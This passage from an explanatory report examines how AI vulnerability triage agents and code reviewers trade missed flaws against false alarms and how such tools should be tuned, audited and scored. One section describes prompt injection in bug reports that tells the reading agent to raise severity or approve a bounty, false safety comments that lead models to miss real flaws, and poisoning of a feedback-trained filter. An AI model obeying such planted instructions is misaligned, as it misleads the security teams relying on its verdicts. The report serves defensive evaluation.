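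On 764 past reports, the agent agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. Elastic doesn't say how many of the roughly 115 disagreements were valid reports that the agent rejected. Elastic reports that, during tuning, the agent accepted too many claims of injection flaws and was too strict about claims of cross-site scripting.

After five rounds of tuning, the agent judged 84% of a 300-report sample correctly, which leaves 48 errors, and its precision was 68%. These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of valid reports it rejected, which depends on how many reports it accepted. If it accepted 90, about 29 of those were invalid, and the other 19 errors were valid reports that it rejected. The sample would then contain about 80 valid reports, for a miss rate of 24%. The miss rate would be about 11% if it accepted 120 reports and about 41% if it accepted 60.

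The 85% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the 764 reports people rejected. If they had rejected 80%, an agent that rejected everything would agree with them 80% of the time. Elastic says most of its analysts' time goes on reports they close as invalid. It also tuned its rules on its full history of 3,317 reports and doesn't say it kept the 764 separate, so agreement on new reports may be lower. Elastic acknowledges that performance on new reports is what matters and plans to publish figures.

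Elastic argues that the agent's accuracy affects only efficiency, not safety, because a person reviews every report. This holds only if reviewers examine a report marked "reject" as carefully as they would have without the agent's advice. If they spend thirty seconds on it instead of thirty minutes, they will repeat many of the agent's mistakes.

### How a report can mislead the agent that reads it

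The writer of a report has an interest in the verdict, and Elastic considers the report's framing the largest source of triage errors by both people and AI. When a report calls a flaw critical, the reader tends to start from that judgement. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of the agent adopted the report's language without checking it, so the second agent now scores severity independently.

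A report can also contain a prompt injection, meaning text that gives instructions to the AI reading it, such as to raise the severity or approve a bounty. Elastic's main defence is to restrict the agent to producing an analysis for a person to read. It can't send messages to reporters or use the company's HackerOne account. This limits the damage, but the analysis can still be wrong. The second agent reads the same report, so one hidden instruction could mislead both.

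Reporters usually want their findings accepted, so most manipulation of this kind would cause false positives. But someone who has planted a flaw, or wants to keep one for later use, would want the filter to dismiss it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that AI models are easier to fool into missing a real flaw than into reporting a false one. They gave models C and C++ functions along with notes that appeared to come from a static analyzer. Some notes falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. The false assurances reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

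Warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. When given false assurances, one model was 12 points more accurate if a separate step first checked each note against the code and the model was then shown which notes were wrong. A second model gained about half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant. A filter should therefore check any claim that code is safe before relying on it, including claims in code comments.

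An attacker could also gradually send many false reports about one component until the filter learns to treat all reports about it as probably false. Elastic's agent is protected for now because its rules don't change in response to new reports. The company plans to feed human decisions back into the system, which could make it more accurate but would also make this attack possible.

### Suppress, rank or audit

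Automatic suppression saves the most time, but nobody sees its mistakes. Xiong and Zhang advise against using it unconditionally. Ranking keeps every alert, but a team that has time for only the first 100 of 1,000 has in effect suppressed the other 900. Still, ranking lets the team adjust how many alerts it reviews. If three of the last 20 were real, the reviewers should probably keep reading. But a model that wrongly scores weak hashing as harmless will put all such flaws near the bottom, and reviewers may stop long before they reach them.

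Some teams may decide that no AI filter is good enough. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for vulnerabilities in skills, add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. They reviewed 848 flagged packages by hand and confirmed 315 as vulnerable. An AI judge given only the lines around each suspicious command would have kept 90.5% of the real flaws, while one given the whole function would have kept only 63.5%.

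One compromise is to let the filter suppress findings automatically and have people check a random sample of them. The sample gives an estimate of how many real flaws the filter hides, and each one found may point to a fault in the filter that the team can fix.

### How many discarded findings to check

Suppose a share *q* of the findings the filter discards are real flaws. The chance that a random sample of *n* discarded findings contains no real flaws is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so a larger share would be unlikely to produce a clean sample. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen discarded findings and find no real flaws, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all discarded findings are real.

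That 1% is not the filter's miss rate. Suppose the filter discarded 9,000 findings and kept 400 that proved real. One percent of 9,000 is 90, so the filter may have lost as many as 90 of 490 real flaws, or 18%. To show that it retained at least a share *r* of them, the auditors need a clean sample of about

*n* = 3 × *D* × *r* / (*K* × (1 − *r*))

where *D* is the number of discards and *K* the number of real flaws kept.

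| Share of real flaws retained, at least | Discards to check, if none is real | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 270 | 45 hours |
| 90% | about 610 | 100 hours |
| 95% | about 1,280 | 215 hours |

Checking all 9,000 would take 1,500 hours. The sample sizes in the table are minimums, because finding one real flaw among the sampled discards raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the 95% target would then require about 2,000 checks. The rarer real flaws are among the alerts, the larger the sample must be, so audits take longest for the noisy tools that most need a filter.

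Li, Guo and colleagues audited the first stage of their search, a simple pattern-matching filter that had discarded 15,320 packages containing code. A random sample of 200 discards contained one vulnerable package, which put the upper limit on vulnerable discards at 2.4%, or about 370 packages. The team had confirmed only 315 vulnerable packages among those the filter kept, so the sample could not rule out that the filter had discarded more than half of all the vulnerable packages.

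They got a better estimate by searching the discards for code that the filter was likely to miss. They checked 90 of the 172 matches and estimated that the filter had lost about 39 vulnerable packages, or 11%. Nearly all the losses occurred because the filter skipped two types of JavaScript file. When they included those files, they confirmed 32 more vulnerable packages. A targeted search can find only the kinds of mistake that someone suspects, so a team still needs a random sample to catch the others.

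The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every real flaw they see. If they overlook half, the true limit is twice as high. They should therefore judge each discarded finding without seeing the filter's explanation, which may be persuasive but wrong. A team can combine samples from several months to reach the size it needs, but only while the filter stays the same. A new model or prompt may discard different flaws, so the count has to start again.

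## How should an AI auditor or code reviewer be tuned?

Tuning changes what a tool looks for and reports, before any filter is applied to its findings. The best-documented examples involve AI code reviewers, which comment on pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval to be merged into a project's main code).

### What each control does

Some controls only exchange one kind of error for the other. Others give the tool better evidence, so precision and recall can rise together.

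| Control | Effect | Can it improve both at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on what to report | "Everything" favours recall, "only serious and certain bugs" favours precision | Yes, if they supply facts the tool lacked |
| Confidence cut-off | A higher cut-off raises precision and lowers recall | No |
| Repeated runs | Pooling all findings raises recall, keeping only repeated ones raises precision | Yes, with a suitable voting rule |
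| Thinking budget | Gives the tool more time to search or to check | Yes |
| Repository access and code execution | Shows how a change affects other code and whether a fault occurs | Yes |
| Training rewards | Determine which errors the model learns to avoid | Yes |
| Limit on findings per review | Cuts reading time and recall | No, though precision rises if the best findings come first |

Instructions can supply facts that the changed code doesn't show. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, tested rules that OpenAI's code reviewer reads from a file in the repository. One real rule protects the names of certain internal messages because another OpenAI product listens for them. Without the rule, renaming a message looks like routine tidying. The reviewer found 98% of the expected violations with such rules, compared with 58.3% without them. This shows that the reviewer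 can apply a written rule, which is easier than finding a flaw nobody foresaw. Srikanth also tested harmless changes but gave no false positive rate for them, and warned that broad rules easily create noise.

A numerical setting can have the same effect as an instruction to report more or less. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), describes CriticGPT, an early OpenAI model that wrote lists of problems in short programs. For each program, the system scored the quality of 28 candidate lists and added a bonus for every problem listed. A larger bonus favoured longer lists, which caught more bugs but contained more invented problems. People who edited CriticGPT's lists did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of the bonus, because they could delete invented problems without losing as many real ones.

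Repeated runs can be used to reduce either missed flaws or false alarms. Suppose the runs are independent, and each has a 30% chance of reporting a particular real flaw and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm. The 30% figure is roughly the success rate when Park and Yun reran AFuzz on bugs it had already found.

| Reporting rule | Chance of reporting the real flaw | Chance of reporting the false alarm |
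|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 5% |
| Found in any of five runs | 83% | 23% |
| Found in at least two of five runs | 47% | 2% |

The last rule beats a single run on both counts but takes five times as much computation. If the model misreads a piece of code the same way every time, no voting rule will correct the mistake.

Running different tools may find more issues than rerunning one. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which summarises tests by Zhang and colleagues, reports that four review agents flagged largely different issues, though their combined score was only 41.5%.

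An AI reviewer can use more thinking time to search for bugs or to check its findings. In OpenAI's tests, a small budget recovered a large share of the known serious bugs, and extra budget mostly reduced false alarms. However, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, its review command reports only the most confident findings at low effort, while high effort covers more and may include doubtful ones. A team should therefore measure what an effort setting does before assuming that raising it reduces false alarms.

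A limit on the number of findings is best applied only to minor ones. Anthropic suggests posting at most five minor comments per review and giving only a count of the rest. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in the company's own use, reviews of changes over 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 issues. A limit of five on all findings would hide at least a third of those issues.

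### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for putting precision first. The team trained a reviewer as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI.

The reviewer should make the comments that maximise

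*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost. This is the rule behind the reporting threshold with different names: the cost saved is the benefit *B*, verification is *V* and the harm of a false alarm is *F*. A correct comment can still have negative value. Pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook saves almost nothing, but somebody has to read the comment.

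Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall to gain developers' trust, because people bypass a noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. They call this balance an "opinionated guess" and let each project adjust it. The published formula has no numbers, so outsiders can't check whether the guess fits OpenAI's own costs.

Verifying an AI reviewer's comment can take longer than expected. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described thinking a Codex comment was wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was right. A developer who gave up after ten minutes would have counted it as a false positive.

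The reviewer improved most clearly when it had more context. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. For example, a change that removes a length check from a function looks dangerous by itself. Searching the repository may show that every caller already checks the length, which prevents a false alarm, or that one caller doesn't, which confirms the flaw. Further training for code review made comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to make these assessments, but Trębacz concedes that they found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain.

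### A stricter checker for training

Trębacz and colleagues want a different checker for training code-writing models. During training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and an automatic checker helps decide which to reward. If the checker misses a bug, training rewards the faulty code and makes similar mistakes more likely. A false alarm reduces the reward for one good attempt, but no developer has to investigate it. The checker can also use extra information about the task, which reduces guesswork about what the programmer wanted.

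False alarms from an over-sensitive checker may train a model to write overly cautious code, or to adopt a style that the checker accepts whether or not the code is safe. McAleese and colleagues said in 2024 that they didn't know the best balance between false alarms and missed bugs for training, and that the ideal test, training a separate model at each setting, was too expensive. OpenAI's later preference for over-sensitive checks in training is plausible, but the company has not published such a comparison.

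### What "acted on" leaves out

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These figures can differ from precision because some developers ignore correct comments and others make harmless but needless changes. Up to 47% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments would count as effective false positives by Google's older standard, compared with the 10% that Google allowed for its own checks, most of which were much simpler.

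Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's, because a comment that a developer ignores without clicking anything counts against OpenAI's figure but not Anthropic's.

None of these figures measures recall either. The reviewer left no comments on about 64% of the pull requests that Codex wrote, and nobody knows how many of those contained a flaw. OpenAI did test recall on known issues, but these came from human-checked comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test left out flaws that reviewer had missed. The company also saw fewer pull requests that needed a bug fix after merging, which is better evidence but still weak for security, because a vulnerability can stay unnoticed for years.

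*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) defines its AI reviewer's recall as the reviewer's share of all the suggestions that developers adopted. If the AI makes six adopted suggestions and people make four, its recall is 60%, even if everybody missed 50 other flaws.

Code written entirely by Codex poses a further problem because the same underlying model also reviews it. The reviewer recovered fewer known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as its reasoning time decreased. Trębacz and colleagues still consider it similarly effective on both. Developers acted on a smaller share of its comments on Codex's code, which could mean that the reviewer makes more mistakes there or that developers care less about code they didn't write.

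OpenAI's 2026 publications still emphasize precision. On GitHub, OpenAI's Codex reviewer posts only issues in its two highest priority classes, according to *Codex code review in GitHub*. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that a separate security scanner's false positive rate fell by more than half during testing, and that overrated severity fell by more than 90%. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates or say how many real flaws the scanner stopped reporting.

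### The case for recall

The opposite view is that a security reviewer should report anything that might be serious, because a missed bug may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes time to read. Linux developers have argued about this since March 2026, when Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, a system of AI agents that reviews changes to the Linux kernel. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) says the system is meant to help maintainers catch bugs.

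Gushchin reported that Sashiko had found 53% of 1,000 recent kernel bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier (announcement quoted in Stoakes, 2026, *Re: Introduce Sashiko*). Human reviewers had missed all 1,000. Gushchin later added that earlier instructions, which leaned heavily towards avoiding false positives, had probably made Sashiko miss real bugs, though there was no hard data on how many.

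Andrew Morton, who maintains the Linux kernel's memory management code, wanted to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory there. pbonzini (2026) wrote in *Everyone insane or what?*, on the Linux news site LWN, that most developers they had asked found the false alarms acceptable, and that checking them took about as much effort as answering a human reviewer's questions.

Morton put the hit rate at about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, another memory management maintainer, objected that this was the share of reviews containing a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 each. If findings are independent and equally likely to be right, a 60% hit rate per review implies that only about a third of them are right. On one of Stoakes's own sets of changes, roughly half the feedback was noise, but the reviews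 still led to several fixes.

False alarms also do harm beyond the time spent reading them. In reply to pbonzini, pm215 (2026) argued that answering a mistaken human reviewer at least teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false alarm helps nobody. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, pointed out that developers may introduce new bugs while responding to false reports.

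The Russian news site OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026) reports that in November Phillip Lougher, who created and maintains the Linux file system SquashFS, came close to quitting over AI reviews of his patches. Morton had run Claude Fable on 23 of Lougher's changes. It found a real crash, but Morton considered most of its other comments optional. One comment criticized a check that Lougher had added because Sashiko's review called for it. Two reviewers may find more bugs than one, but someone has to resolve their contradictions before the comments reach the author.

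### Testing both positions

Suppose a month's changes contain ten serious flaws. On its quiet setting, a reviewer reports ten findings, five of them real. On its loud setting, it reports the same ten plus 190 more, and eight of the 200 are real. Each finding takes half an hour to check.

| Hours available | Real flaws found, quiet | Loud, in random order | Loud, most likely first |
|---|---|---|---|
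| 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The last column assumes that the quiet setting's ten findings come first and the rest follow in random order. Without ranking, the loud setting finds more flaws only if the team has more than about 62 hours. With good ranking, the loud setting never finds fewer flaws. A reviewer on the loud setting therefore needs either many people to check its findings or a reliable ranking.

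Severity matters as much as capacity. Finding the three extra flaws takes 95 more hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $3,200 per flaw if reading time is the only cost of false alarms. If each false alarm also does $200 of other harm, the cost rises to about $15,600 per flaw. The loud setting is still worthwhile if finding each flaw is worth $20,000, but at $1,000 per flaw it loses money even without the other harm.

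The argument for putting recall first therefore holds for serious flaws when someone has time to check the reported findings. OpenAI's reviewer mostly comments on ordinary bugs, where putting precision first makes more sense. A single setting would work poorly for both uses.

### How Cloudflare keeps its reviewer quiet

Cloudflare has an AI system that reviews every new code change, separate from the pipeline that audits its existing code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains that an early version of the review system simply gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

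Cloudflare's current system uses up to seven specialised agents, including one for security. A coordinator, running a more capable model, merges duplicates, drops speculative findings and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain. Cloudflare found that the most useful part of an agent's instructions was the list of things not to report. The security agent doesn't report risks with unlikely preconditions, suggestions for extra layers of defence or problems in unchanged code that the change doesn't affect.

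A single warning doesn't block a change, but a critical finding does. Engineers can force approval by commenting "break glass", which they did for 288 of 48,095 pull requests (0.6%) in the first month. The system completed 131,246 reviews that month, with an average of 1.2 findings each.

The low number of overrides suggests that engineers tolerate the system. It doesn't show that the blocking findings were right, because an engineer may find it easier to make a needless change than to override the reviewer. An author can also close a finding by replying "won't fix". That is sensible for style findings, but closing a critical security finding should require a second person's agreement.

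Cloudflare's table shows a higher share of critical findings for the general code quality agent (6,460 of 74,898, or 8.6%) than for the security agent (484 of 11,985, or 4%), although Cloudflare states that the security agent has the highest share. Many critical findings therefore come from an agent that isn't looking specifically for security flaws.

Cloudflare has a strong reason to limit false alarms. If each of the 48,095 pull requests had one extra false alarm, and each alarm took an engineer half an hour, the total would be about 24,000 hours a month, the working time of roughly 150 engineers.

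Small changes get fewer agents unless they touch files whose paths suggest security, such as a folder named "auth". This saves money but can miss flaws in files whose paths don't suggest security. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. Anthropic's reviewer caught it. Its reviews cost $15–25 on average, compared with $1.19 at Cloudflare.

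Cloudflare's reviewer mostly ignores old bugs, while Sashiko reads the surrounding code and reports the ones it finds. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* estimates that 19% of Sashiko's reviews with findings contain at least one bug that the author of the change didn't introduce. In those reviews, old bugs take up 28% of the text on average. The recipient may feel obliged to fix somebody else's mistake.

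Cloudflare and Sashiko's developers have each published figures for the error they worry about more. Cloudflare reports how few findings its engineers receive and how seldom they object to them, but it does not report recall. Sashiko's developers measured recall on known bugs and found false positives much harder to measure.

### Thresholds for four settings

The right reporting threshold depends on who checks the findings and what else they could be doing. The table applies the earlier formula, with an hour again costing $100 and a false alarm doing $200 of extra harm unless noted below. The dollar figures are illustrative, so a team should replace them with its own.

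| Setting | Serious flaw ($20,000) | Moderate flaw ($5,000) | Minor flaw ($1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before merging | 1.2% | 4.8% | 21% |
| Full audit of a critical library | 0.15% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Reports sent to another project | 9.9% | 38% | never |
| Continuous scanning of one's own code | 1.5% | 5.8% | 25% |

During review before merging, the code's author still remembers it, so checking a reported flaw takes only half an hour. Models can't reliably distinguish a 1% chance that a flaw is real from a 3% chance, and authors' time is scarce, so sensible thresholds for reporting are about 5% for serious flaws and 25% for minor ones. Catching an ordinary bug that testing would find within days may be worth only $300, which puts its threshold at 50%.

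**Full audit of a critical library.** The table assumes that checking a lead takes three hours and that each flaw does ten times the usual harm because so many programs depend on the library. False leads never leave the audit team, so they take up only its time. The thresholds are so low that the team's available hours limit how many leads it can check. A team with 400 hours can check about 133, and should start with those of the highest expected value. It should also drop most of Cloudflare's exclusions, because a full audit has to examine unchanged code and an attacker may be able to arrange an unlikely precondition.

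**Reports sent to another project.** The table's figures here are based on a three-hour check by maintainers who have other work worth $500 an hour waiting. A false report wastes $2,000 in all. If a $300 check can rule out false findings, the sender should run it whenever the chance that the finding is false, multiplied by $2,000, exceeds $300, which means whenever the finding is less than 85% likely to be real. The 9.9% threshold applies only to serious findings that the sender cannot check any further, for instance because the test needs special hardware. Minor findings are worth sending only if the sender makes them much quicker to handle. With a reproducer and a tested fix that cut the maintainers' work to half an hour, a minor finding is worth sending if it is at least 42% likely to be real.

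**Continuous scanning of one's own code.** Checking a finding costs $100 here because the company's engineers know the system and can test on it. The scanner can also retest a doubtful finding overnight, so it need not show every candidate to a person immediately. Working thresholds of 5% for serious flaws and 25% for minor ones are reasonable, with automatic retests for anything below them. The scanner must record dismissals, because a false alarm that returns every week and takes five minutes to dismiss each time costs another $430 a year and raises the threshold for a minor flaw from 25% to 45%. But a dismissal should expire when the relevant code changes, or it may hide a real flaw.

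OpenAI reports that its security scanner examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity issues, or about one serious finding per 106 commits. The small number of critical findings shows only that the workload is manageable. The company presents it as a sign of low noise, but a scanner that missed every flaw would report even fewer.

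### Separate channels for certain and speculative findings

A team that uses different thresholds for different severities shouldn't send all its findings to the same place. A developer who sees a nearly certain bug listed beside one with a 5% chance of being real may soon treat both as guesses.

| Finding | Where it should go |
|---|---|
| Probably real and caused by the current change | A comment on the changed line |
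| Serious but uncertain | A small queue for security staff, after an automatic attempt to reproduce it |
| Real but already present before the change | The list of known bugs, assigned to whoever owns that code |
| Minor and uncertain | A log that nobody has to read, with occasional random checks |

Existing tools already do parts of this. Anthropic's reviewer gives old bugs their own label and lists every finding in a summary as well as in comments. This lets a team keep discoveries like one in TrueNAS, a storage system, where the reviewer found that existing code was silently wiping stored encryption keys. In an exchange with Stoakes on the kernel mailing list, Gushchin suggested that Sashiko send all feedback to a change's author but copy in maintainers only for serious concerns. This would protect maintainers' time, though the author would still receive all the noise.

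Severity labels are the weak point of any such system. If a model rates a minor flaw as serious, it lowers the threshold for that finding, from 21% to 1.2% in the merge example. Mythos overrated nearly a third of the valid findings it rated high or critical, so a separate check should confirm the severity before a doubtful finding enters the security queue.

The speculative queue also needs a fixed amount of staff time and a record of results. If one in 20 findings is a real $20,000 flaw and each check costs $500, the team gains about $10,000 for every 20 checks. It breaks even when 2.5% of findings are real. If 120 randomly chosen findings contain no real flaw, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 2.5% of the queue is real, and it should raise the threshold or spend the time elsewhere.

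## How should AI auditors be evaluated?

A team choosing between two tools, or two settings of one tool, needs to know how many flaws each one misses and how many false alarms it raises. Many published tests measure only one of these errors, or combine them in a score that ignores the consequences of each.

### Scores that hide an error

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on 509 vulnerabilities from real projects. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so false positives were impossible and precision was 100% whatever the models answered, as the researchers acknowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.978 out of 1 on the C code, but a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 1.

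The researchers also checked a sample of the explanations by hand and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of them, so it wasn't just guessing. But the test can't measure how often the model would have invented an equally convincing flaw in safe code.

The score in that test was F1, a very common measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

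In the second form, a missed flaw (FN) and a false alarm (FP) reduce the score equally. This equal weighting is only a convention, and in the earlier examples missing a serious flaw cost about forty times as much as a false alarm.

F1 also depends heavily on the share of test items that are vulnerable. Many tests use equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions, and *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) points out that a tool that flags everything scores 0.67 on such a set. In the test set of PrimeVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, only 695 of the 25,911 functions (2.7%) are vulnerable, according to *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026). Flagging everything there would score 0.05. For the same reason, a tool whose reports are correct 80% of the time on a balanced set may be correct only 10% of the time on PrimeVul's.

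Even among balanced tests, the choice of test can matter almost as much as the choice of model. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, scores differed by 0.07 to 0.18 between seven models on the same benchmark, and by 0.05 to 0.16 for the same model across six benchmarks. If two auditors were tested on different code, a small difference in their scores is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

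The PrimeVul paper (Ding et al., 2024) proposed a stricter measure: the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its false positive rate is held to at most 0.5%. On the test set described above, that rate allows about 126 false alarms, so a detector that found half of the vulnerabilities would have a precision of about 73%. A tool can't improve its score on this measure just by flagging more code. But the measure works only for tools that score each item and have an adjustable cut-off, and many current agents only return a list of findings. The 0.5% limit is also arbitrary, and may be too strict for a critical library and too lax for a volunteer project.

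### Putting a price on each error

The F-beta score lets an evaluator give misses more weight:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

The Fβ score equals F1 when β = 1. When β = 2, each miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator.

Expected cost is more direct, because it uses the costs themselves:

cost = FN × (cost of a miss) + FP × (cost of a false alarm)

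For setting the reporting threshold, a false alarm costs *V* + *F*, the cost of checking plus any extra harm. A miss costs *B* − *V*, the lost benefit minus the checking cost saved. With the earlier figures, a false alarm costs $500, and a miss costs $700 for a minor flaw or $19,700 for a serious one.

Suppose two tools search a program with 20 known vulnerabilities. The first reports 12 of them and raises 8 false alarms, and the second reports 18 and raises 62.

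| Cost of one miss | Quiet tool (8 misses, 8 false alarms) | Loud tool (2 misses, 62 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | $9,600 | $32,400 |
| $4,500 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $19,700 | $161,600 | $70,400 |

The quiet tool is cheaper if a miss costs less than nine times as much as a false alarm, and the loud tool is cheaper if it costs more. The quiet tool has the higher F1 score, 0.60 versus 0.36, in both cases because F1 doesn't account for these costs.

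Choosing a larger β doesn't fully solve the problem. The two tools' F-beta scores are equal when β² is 5, and the loud tool scores higher when β² is above 5. If a miss costs a team seven times as much as a false alarm and the team therefore sets β² to 7, it will pick the loud tool, even though that tool is more expensive at that ratio. F-beta ranks the tools differently than cost does because it also gives credit for the number of flaws found.

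For code with a different base rate, a team can estimate the cost per examined item as

*b* × (1 − *r*) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *b*) × *f* × (cost of a false alarm)

where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. This assumes that the tool's recall and false positive rate stay the same on the new code, which they may not. The costs are also uncertain, so an evaluator should publish the four counts and the ratio at which the ranking changes. Readers can then judge which side of the ratio they are on.

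### Testing the vulnerable and the repaired code

A paired test gives the tool a vulnerable function and its repaired version, usually in separate requests. In the static analysis example, one web page recorded an unexpected report name but ran the command anyway. Replacing the bad name with "sales" would fix this in one line. A tool that flags both versions has detected that a visitor's input reaches a command, but has not determined whether the check in between works.

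Each pair has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Tool that flips a coin | Tool that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared | 25% | 0% |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | 25% | 100% |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | 25% | 0% |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | 25% | 0% |

*CLEAR* (2026), which credits this way of scoring to PrimeVul, also reports a combined score that discounts reversed pairs. This is sensible because a tool that guesses will reverse about as many pairs as it gets right.

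The first version of Rajan's *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) reported that MultiVer, a system of four AI agents, had 82.7% recall on PyVul, a collection of vulnerable Python functions. For the current version, Rajan ran a paired test that also gave MultiVer the repaired functions, and it flagged 85% of them. Together with the recall, this implies a precision of about 49%, no better than flagging every function. MultiVer classified both functions correctly in only 2% of the 100 pairs.

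MultiVer reported a function if any of its agents flagged it. When a test contains only vulnerable code, adding agents this way can't lower the score, and the paper's first version reported a gain from combining them. The paired test showed that the extra agents added false alarms at the same rate as correct detections.

Rajan then tested seven models as single agents. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were clearly better than chance, and their answers often cited the CVE or its fix, so they may have remembered some of the flaws from training. When shown both versions side by side, the three Claude 5.5 models picked the vulnerable one 89–96% of the time. However, always picking the shorter version was right in 82% of cases, presumably because repairs tend to add code.

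Paired tests can also show whether a change makes a model worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code or only less likely to flag code in general. When Rajan added a comment claiming that the code had already passed an audit, GPT-4.1's recall fell from 74% to 57%, but the model also became less likely to flag the repaired code. The same comment made Claude Opus models more likely to flag both the vulnerable and the repaired code.

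*SBVUL* (2026) reports a November 2026 test on 200 pairs from PrimeVul. Claude Opus 5.5 got 84 pairs right (42%) at its highest effort setting and 78 (39%) at medium effort. DeepSeek V4.1 flagged both versions in 54% of pairs, while Qwen 3.8 cleared both in 107 of the 200. A team that must avoid misses should judge DeepSeek and Qwen very differently from one that must avoid false alarms, so an evaluation should report all four outcomes, not just the share of correct pairs.

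The 42% doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is wrong most of the time when it audits a program. The test covers single functions, but a repair may depend on code elsewhere that an agent could look up. The "harmless" label on a repaired function can also be wrong, because fixing one flaw doesn't remove any others. One of *SBVUL*'s scoring methods therefore counts a flag on repaired code as a false alarm only if the model's explanation points to the flaw that developers fixed.

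Repaired functions are also much harder to recognise as safe than most harmless code, because they look almost the same as vulnerable code. A tool that flags 50% of them might flag only 2% of ordinary functions. A paired test shows whether a tool recognises the flaw itself, but evaluators also need to test the tool on ordinary code to predict how many false alarms it will raise in a project.

### A contest that charged for wrong answers

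In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in summer 2025, teams lost points for wrong submissions. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on challenges based on real C and Java programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gave systems up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch that fixed one. Points fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Systems could also earn a bonus for linking an input, a patch and an alert that concerned the same flaw, but they lost the same number of points for a wrong link.

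For each challenge, DARPA multiplied a system's total by an accuracy multiplier:

1 − (1 − *a*)⁴

where *a* is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. Suppose a careful and a careless team each make nine accurate submissions, worth 30 points before the multiplier.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate submissions | 9 | 9 |
| Inaccurate submissions | 1 | 36 |
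| Share accurate | 90% | 20% |
| Multiplier | 0.9999 | 0.5904 |
| Final score | 30.0 | 17.7 |

The rule was lenient on occasional errors. Even a team with half of its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its points.

The multiplier also determines how likely a finding must be to be correct before it is worth submitting. For a team with ten accurate submissions worth 30 points and no inaccurate ones, another finding that would earn 2 points is worth submitting if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. If the team also had ten inaccurate submissions, this threshold would be about 15%. The scoring therefore penalizes the first false report much less than the eleventh, although a maintainer would take as long to check either one.

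The scoring counted inputs that didn't reproduce a crash, patches that fixed nothing and redundant patches as inaccurate. It didn't penalize duplicate crashes or crashes caused by a faulty harness, although a maintainer would have to spend time on both.

### How the scoring changed what teams did

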